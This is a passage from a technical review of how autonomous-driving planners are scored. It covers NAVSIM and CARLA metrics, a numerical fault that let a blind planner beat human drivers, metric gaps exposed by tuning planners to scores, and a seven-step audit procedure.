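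Baniodeh and colleagues then adapted each model to follow a route and ran it in 30-second closed-loop simulations. Some of the other road users replayed recordings, while learned models controlled the rest. A run counted as a failure if the planner caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The number of failures η also fell with the training computation C, approximately as

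```
η = a·C^b + K
```

Here b is negative, and K is the number of failures that remain no matter how much compute the developers add. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, because the open-loop loss and the closed-loop failures both fell as the models grew.

Baniodeh and colleagues think their results differ from those of earlier studies because the earlier studies compared planners with different designs and training objectives. Wang and colleagues cite their report as showing that the relationship between offline scores and closed-loop driving does not hold across designs, but Baniodeh and colleagues did not test that.

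Two choices by Baniodeh and colleagues make the open-loop and closed-loop scores more likely to agree. They adjusted every model to be about equally assertive before the comparison, which removes differences in caution that might make the scores diverge. They also counted departing from the human's progress as a failure, so the closed-loop test partly measures imitation, as the open-loop loss does. Separate collision counts would show more clearly whether the larger models were safer.

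*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports related results from another simulator. As the training set grew, collisions and departures from the road fell and progress towards the goal rose, though the gains for an imitation planner levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. These results confirm that more data can improve closed-loop driving, but they don't show that an open-loop score can pick the better of two planners.

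An open-loop score can fail to predict closed-loop driving even within one design if developers change something other than scale. Dauner and colleagues tested a version of PDM-Open that doesn't use the lane's centre line. When they added two seconds of past motion as an input, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score with replayed traffic fell from 50 to 34.

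## Testing the score with planners that should fail and planners tuned to it

A correlation study needs many planners, and it covers only the kinds of driving those planners produce. Two smaller experiments can find faults in the score that a correlation study misses. In one, the evaluator runs planners that plainly drive badly and checks that they score poorly. In the other, a developer tunes a planner to the score, and the evaluator checks what else about its driving has changed.

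### Planners that should lose

Testing a planner that never moves shows whether a measure requires progress. Such a planner scores zero on CARLA's Driving Score because it completes none of the route. But it would score close to 100% on Bench2Drive's original comfort measure, because a stationary vehicle passes every comfort check. Running this planner once would have revealed the problem, which Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found by analysing eight real planners.

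Testing a planner that drives at constant speed shows whether the scenes require any reaction. A program that drove ten Bench2Drive routes at 5 m/s without using its sensors scored 48.57, within five points of UniAD and VAD. It finished two routes without fault, compared with three each for UniAD and VAD. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then stopped the controller from replacing the planners' steering. They also moved the route points closer to the vehicle, because UniAD had been trained with points about 5 m ahead but received points about 65 m ahead in the test. After these changes, VAD's score rose to 59.32, but UniAD's fell to 26.06, far below the constant-speed program's score. Ten routes are too few for a firm ranking, but the constant-speed program's result makes the original scores weak evidence that either planner uses its cameras well.

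NAVSIM papers often include a blind planner similar to AD-MLP, a small network that receives the vehicle's own motion but no sensor data. *CLOVER* (2026) lists the blind planner's PDMS as 65.6, compared with 84.0 for TransFuser and 94.8 for the human drivers. The blind planner ranks below both, as it should, but mainly because it leaves the road more often, with a drivable-area score of 77.3 against TransFuser's 92.8. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions is 93.0 against TransFuser's 97.7, so in most scenes a planner can avoid an at-fault collision without detecting other road users.

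An evaluator can also test a single decision this way. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tests CARLA planners at gaps of different widths, some too narrow for the car. One planner that never stopped at the too-narrow gaps got a higher Driving Score than the planners that always stopped, but another got a lower one, so the score evidently depends on things other than this decision. The paper's own measure counts a decision as correct if the planner passes cleanly where the car fits and stops where it doesn't.

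It is less obvious how a score should rank an overcautious planner. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* reports a test on 36 routes in which progress was removed from the planner's goals. Collisions fell from 10 to 2, and collisions per kilometre from 3.18 to 0.79, but completed routes also fell from 22 to 15 and the Driving Score from 63.57 to 53.13. The cautious version is therefore better than the original by collision rate but worse by Driving Score. Evaluators should decide which version ought to win before running such a test, because otherwise any result will look reasonable.

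### The blind planner that beat human drivers

In an August 2026 test of this kind on NAVSIM v2, the bad planners scored highest. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, built a planner called Ignore-All whose only input is the ego vehicle's current speed. It drives straight ahead and accelerates towards 15 m/s, following the IDM formula for an empty road. At 10 m/s, for example, it accelerates at 1.2 m/s². A second planner follows the lanes of its route but also ignores all other road users.

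Ignore-All had a single-stage EPDMS of 79.6 on the 12,146 scenes of NAVSIM's standard test set, and the lane-following planner scored 79.2. A replay of the human drivers scored 74.0, the learned planner DiffusionDrive 73.7 and PDM-Closed 67.1. Chance does not explain Ignore-All's lead over the humans, which had a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 6.6 points. Nor does yielding traffic, because the lead was about the same when other vehicles replayed their recorded motion.

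Wei and colleagues traced the result to a numerical fault, which affected the score in five steps:

1. A plan lists positions and headings, but the tracking controller also needs speeds. NAVSIM estimates them by solving a system of linear equations.
2. With the software versions in NAVSIM's public specification, the numerical library returned a wildly wrong solution. In one example, the correct starting speed was about 12.5 m/s, and the library's answer was −491 m/s.
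3. The controller followed these speeds, and the simulated vehicle shot off the road. In a sample of 32 scenes, the median plan ended 20 m from its start, but the median simulated path ended 5.1 km away.
4. NAVSIM processes the human trajectory in the same way, so the human driver also appeared to leave the road in nearly every scene.
5. The forgiveness rule, which exists to excuse justified infractions and labelling errors, then turned the planners' failures into passes.

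For Ignore-All, the rule changed a fail to a pass in more than 99.9% of scenes for drivable area, driving direction and lane keeping, but in under 3% of scenes for collisions and time to collision, because a vehicle several kilometres away has no other road users near it. With the road checks effectively removed, those two components had much more influence on the ranking. Ignore-All failed the collision check in 4.9% of scenes, the human replay in 10.7% and PDM-Closed in 16.7%. This order may reflect how far the fault moved each vehicle. The median deviation from the plan was 68 km for Ignore-All, 7 km for the human replay and 4 km for PDM-Closed, and a vehicle that leaves the scene faster has less time to hit anyone.

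To confirm the explanation, Wei and colleagues removed one factor at a time. They bypassed the fault by calculating speeds directly from positions for both the planner and the human.

| Condition | Human replay | PDM-Closed | Lane-following blind planner | Ignore-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present, forgiveness on | 74.0 | 67.1 | 79.2 | 79.6 |
| Fault present, forgiveness off | 0.0 | 0.1 | – | 0.0 |
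| Fault bypassed, forgiveness on | 88.9 | 86.2 | 45.1 | 13.3 |

Forgiveness made the scores look plausible and hid the fault, which would have been obvious without it because every score was about zero. In the last row, the lane-following planner scores 32 points more than Ignore-All because it follows the road, but still 44 points less than the human drivers.

Different component weights would not have helped. In the 574 scenes where the ego vehicle was closing in on a vehicle just ahead, no choice of weights put PDM-Closed more than 0.17 points above Ignore-All. Displacement error, despite its weaknesses, would have revealed the problem, since Ignore-All's error in these scenes averaged 7.63 m, compared with 0.54 m for the camera-based planner LTFv6.

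The finding is limited because the fault arose in one documented software configuration, NAVSIM 2.2 with an older version of the numerical library NumPy. When Wei and colleagues ran the same scoring code on 450 scenes with a newer version of NumPy, the human replay scored 98.8 and Ignore-All scored 12.5. Replacing only the routine that solves the equations also put Ignore-All last, but the human replay then scored 62.8 or 66.1, depending on the replacement. Ranking the planners correctly therefore doesn't guarantee that their scores are right.

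Wei and colleagues cannot tell how many published results the fault affected, since papers rarely list their numerical libraries, but some were clearly unaffected. When they rescored one planner's published two-stage output, they got 41.74 with the newer library, matching the reported 41.7, and 0 with the older one. *DriveSuprim*, by Yao, Li and colleagues, lists an EPDMS of 90.3 for human drivers and 64.0 for the blind network, with drivable-area scores of 100 and 77.9. The fault would have made the two drivable-area scores almost identical.

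Even without this fault, the score depends on the software version. *CLOVER* reports an EPDMS of 90.4 for its own planner with the current official code and 87.2 with the original code, which handled the forgiveness rule differently. Many papers claim improvements smaller than this 3.2-point difference.

### Where a difference between plans disappears

Bad planners reveal gross errors in a score. A planner that already drives fairly well can exploit subtler gaps, especially if its developers train it to raise the score. In September 2026, Zhu and colleagues looked for such gaps in PDMS by treating the calculation as a chain:

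```
plan → tracking → measurement → thresholds → aggregation → score
```

Tracking turns the plan into simulated motion. Measurement extracts quantities such as acceleration or the distance driven in an oncoming lane. Thresholds convert these quantities into sub-scores, and aggregation combines them into the final score. If two plans produce identical results at any of these steps, training on the score cannot make a planner choose the better one.

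Driving direction does not affect the final PDMS, because it has no weight in the score. To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues took trajectories that follow the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 m without changing their speed. They kept the pairs in which both versions passed the collision and road checks, had the same comfort and time-to-collision results, and differed by less than 0.1 m in progress. This left 42 pairs from 37 scenes. The shifted versions drove an average of 8.80 m against the traffic, yet the average PDMS differed by only about 0.00002. If driving direction were a gate, the shifted versions would have scored 0.797 lower.

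NAVSIM's comfort check is pass/fail, so most differences in comfort don't affect the score. Across 291,504 tests, each of one planner on one scene, the check failed 410 times, or 0.14%. One of its six parts can never fail, because NAVSIM's vehicle model always reports a sideways acceleration of zero. Very different plans therefore often get the same score. DiffusionDrive's second version chooses among 800 candidate plans, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes several of them tied for the best PDMS. An average tie included 147 plans, whose peak sideways accelerations ranged from about 1 m/s² to 6.3 m/s², which is above NAVSIM's comfort limit of 4.89 m/s².

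The simulated controller that tracks each plan also removes some differences between plans before scoring. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed the zigzags in DiffusionDrive v2's plans, about 70% of the variation in heading disappeared, but the average PDMS changed by less than 0.01 because the controller had already been smoothing them. This is harmless if the vehicle's real controller does the same, but if it doesn't, the problem won't show in the score.

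### What changes when developers tune a planner

These gaps matter mainly if training leads planners into them. Zhu and colleagues compared released planners before and after their developers tuned them to PDMS or a similar objective. Most learned first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning with PDMS as all or part of the reward. TOAD instead leaves the trained planner DrivoR unchanged and, during driving, searches for a plan with a higher predicted PDMS.

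The table shows scores out of 100 on NAVSIM's standard test set. Heading jitter is the sum, in radians, of the changes in the plan's turning from one half-second to the next, so a lower value means a smoother plan.

| Planner | PDMS | EPDMS for the same plans | Driving direction | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 83.4 → 85.4 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 84.2 → 85.9 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
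| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 85.4 → 87.3 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive, v1 to v2 | 88.1 → 90.9 | 85.2 → 85.5 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 71.5 → 81.2 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| DrivoR with TOAD | 94.8 → 94.9 | 89.3 → 89.0 | 96.9 → 96.5 | 0.39 → 0.25 |

Tuning raised the PDMS of both versions of ReCogDrive, but they drove against the traffic slightly more often and their plans became much less smooth. On EPDMS, a broader score that also checks driving direction, they gained about half as much, and DiffusionDrive's gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The driving-direction scores fell by only about one point, so tuning did not make the planners reckless.

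NoRD is a counterexample, since it improved on every measure in the table and kept about 90% of its gain under EPDMS. It started with the lowest PDMS, so its training could fix obvious failures such as leaving the road. It also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, which may rule out strange plans, though nobody has tested whether this explains the result.

TOAD's search penalizes discomfort and large departures from the original plan. Zhu and colleagues found that, after ten rounds of search on difficult scenes, the plans TOAD used scored 93.1 for driving direction, compared with 90.6 for the candidates with the highest predicted PDMS. Driving direction improved slightly in a version of TOAD tuned to the components of EPDMS, which counts direction. These results suggest that penalties in the search and a broader target score can both help.

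### Tracking and direct playback

A tuned planner may also depend on the controller that follows its plans. Zhu and colleagues tested this in the WorldEngine simulator on 288 four-second scenes, chosen because another planner had failed in them. The planners replanned every half second while other road users followed their recorded motion.

Each planner drove every scene under two conditions. With tracking, the usual LQR controller and bicycle model followed the plan. With direct playback, the simulator put the vehicle exactly where the plan placed it half a second later and took its new speed from the plan. Each planner's first plan was the same in both conditions. The table gives PDMS, on a scale of 0 to 1, for the path the vehicle drove.

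| Planner | Tracking, before → after tuning | Change | Playback, before → after tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| DrivoR with TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

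Reinforcement training made both versions of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive much better with tracking and much worse with playback. NoRD and TOAD improved in both conditions, even though TOAD's PDMS on the standard test set had barely changed.

Qwen-Drive's failures were mostly departures from the road. After reinforcement training, they rose from 26 scenes to 111 with playback but fell from 66 to 27 with tracking. The increase with playback came from replanning. When Zhu and colleagues held the tuned planner's first plan fixed for the whole four seconds, switching from tracking to playback lowered its score by only 0.005.

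With playback, each new plan's speed was on average 2.17 m/s higher than the previous plan's speed for the same moment. With tracking, the increase was 0.58 m/s. In an earlier playback run, 83% of the tuned planner's plans included braking in their second half-second, but the vehicle drove only the first half-second of each plan, so the braking kept being postponed. In one scene, the vehicle accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road. The version trained only by imitation reached the junction in that scene at about 3 m/s.

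Tracking is closer to real driving because a real car has inertia and a controller, while playback permits motion that no car could perform. The losses under playback therefore can't be used to predict crashes on the road, but they do show that the benefit of the training depended on the controller. A car with a different controller may not get the same benefit. The scenes were also short and unusually difficult, and the traffic could not react.

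### When a higher plan score means worse driving

In November 2026, four of the five researchers followed up with *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which adapted a released planner to a new vehicle using recordings from 13.2 km of downtown driving. They first trained the planner to imitate the recorded drivers, then compared several rewards for reinforcement learning. They scored it open-loop with a version of EPDMS that adds checks for stop signs and crosswalks, and tested it closed-loop on 90 four-second events with camera images from a generative video model.

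| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Reward for the whole plan | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Reward for the path actually driven | 0.763 | 94.4% | 2.6% |
| Reward for the driven path, with human-like speed changes | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The version with the best open-loop score did worst in closed loop. After imitation training, the first part of the planner's output was on average 0.64 m/s faster than the vehicle's current speed. After training that rewarded the whole plan, the excess was 0.70 m/s. Such an excess hardly affects the open-loop score. Making the first part of human trajectories 1 m/s faster changed the average score by less than 0.001. In closed loop, however, the vehicle drives the first part of a new plan after every replanning step, so the excess can accumulate. Seven steps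 at 0.70 m/s each would add about 5 m/s if nothing else slowed the vehicle. Rewarding both the driven path and human-like speed changes nearly eliminated the excess.

The drop in success from 84.4% to 78.1% is about six of the 90 events, so chance may have contributed. The gap between 78.1% and 94.4% is about 15 events, which is harder to attribute to chance. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on NAVSIM scenes, however, rewarding the whole plan raised closed-loop success slightly, from 88.3% to 89.6%.

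### Scores above the human driver's

Human drivers have a PDMS of 94.8, but a higher score does not necessarily mean better-than-human driving, as DriveSuprim, the planner by Yao and colleagues, shows. It predicts a score for each of 8,192 fixed trajectories, shortlists the best 256 and chooses one. In a separate calculation, the researchers used the true PDMS to pick the best of the planner's top-ranked candidates.

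| Candidates to pick from | No at-fault collision | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 96.2 | 86.5 | 91.9 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 98.0 | 89.6 | 94.5 |
| 16 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 256 | 100 | 99.9 | 97.1 | 98.7 |
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

No planner could reach 98.7 this way on the road, because calculating the true score requires knowing where everyone will go in the next four seconds. The result means the shortlist nearly always contains a plan with an excellent score, and the planner's difficulty is recognising it.

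The chosen plan is also no safer than the human's by this measure. The human drivers already have perfect averages for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, so only progress leaves room for a meaningful gain. The selected plans cover more ground in four seconds than the humans did, and their progress score is 9.6 points higher. Progress has 5/12 of the weight in PDMS, so this difference adds 4.0 points to the total, which is the entire lead over the human drivers. The table from Yao and colleagues therefore does not support their claim that ideal selection can surpass human drivers on safety-critical metrics.

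Published scores sometimes rely on the same kind of selection. According to *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026), the planner AutoVLA has a reported PDMS of 92.1 when the evaluator picks the best of six plans, and 89.1 otherwise. The paper objects that this selection leaks test information and breaks NAVSIM's rules. A fair alternative is to train a second network to choose a plan without that information. With such a network and twelve plans per scene, the paper's own planner improved from 90.4 to 92.7.

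Some planners now reach the human score of 94.8 without such selection. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists DriveZero, which uses cameras and no human demonstrations, at that score. The paper's own trajectory teacher, which has privileged information about the scene, scores 95.9.

| Driver | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
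| DriveZero | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| Trajectory teacher | 99.0 | 99.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 | 95.9 |

DriveZero matches the human drivers' overall score because it scores higher on progress, although it is worse on all three safety measures. Its collision score of 99.0 on 12,146 scenes means at-fault collisions in roughly 120 of them, or more if some were with static objects, which lose only half the points. The teacher scores higher overall than the humans while failing the time-to-collision check in nearly 7% of scenes. Near the top of the scale, a planner with a higher PDMS can be one that drives faster and collides more often.

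### The case for tuning to a score

Pure imitation also optimises an imperfect measure, so these results do not mean that developers should go back to it. Displacement error penalises drifting towards a parked car as much as drifting the same distance away from it. A score that includes collisions and road boundaries lets the network learn which of the two is dangerous.

Tuning can also improve closed-loop driving. Plan-R1, a planner for nuPlan, was trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward similar to nuPlan's closed-loop score. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the reinforcement stage raised its score from 85.5 to 88.9 with replayed traffic and from 81.0 to 87.7 with IDM traffic. The planner stayed on the road more reliably (from 94.2 to 98.4 with replayed traffic), while at-fault collisions did not clearly change. The average peak in forward jerk rose from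 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ with replayed traffic, still far below NAVSIM's comfort limit of 4.13.

Gains can also carry over to a different kind of test. *DriveReward* (2026) used a network's prediction of PDMS as the reward for reinforcement learning, which raised a planner's Driving Score from 40.2 to 51.4. Qwen-Drive's road departures also fell by more than half when a tracking controller followed its plans.

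Developers can keep these benefits and close known gaps by rewarding the path the vehicle drives instead of the path it planned, as *Beyond the Benchmark* does. They can also train on behaviour that the benchmark does not score. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains its planner to predict driving direction and uses direction to decide which trajectories may serve as training targets, although direction has no weight in PDMS.

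Once developers tune a planner to a score, the score becomes part of its training. The score can still show that the training worked, but evidence that the planner drives better has to come from something it was not trained on.

### A short audit procedure

The following steps draw on checks by Wei and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. The first four need no training and work for any composite score.

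1. **Check the installation.** Record the versions of the scoring code and numerical libraries, and reproduce a published result. Compare each simulated path with its plan. Wei and colleagues flag a path that strays more than 100 m from the plan or jumps more than 50 m in one time step.
2. **Run planners that should lose.** Include one that stands still, one that holds its speed and one that follows the lane but ignores other road users. Compare them with a replay of the human drivers and a competent planner, and calculate confidence intervals for the gaps.
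3. **Count the excuses.** For each component, report how often the human driver fails and how often the forgiveness rule turns a planner's failure into a pass. A rate near 100% points to a fault in the test rather than to justified infractions.
4. **Change one behaviour at a time.** Take acceptable plans and make them worse in a single respect, such as driving on the wrong side, starting 1 m/s too fast or zigzagging. If the score does not fall, report that behaviour separately.
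5. **Tune a planner to the score.** Before training, choose some measures that the reward leaves out, such as driving direction, peak jerk and minimum distance, and compare them before and after. If training is too expensive, pick the highest-scoring plans from a large set of candidates and examine what they have in common.
6. **Repeat the comparison in closed loop.** Use at least two controllers and two kinds of traffic. Report collisions, road departures and distance driven as well as the total, so that a gain from faster driving cannot pass for a gain in safety.
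7. **Start again after every change to the score.** A new component can close one gap and open another, as the forgiveness rule did when it concealed the numerical fault.
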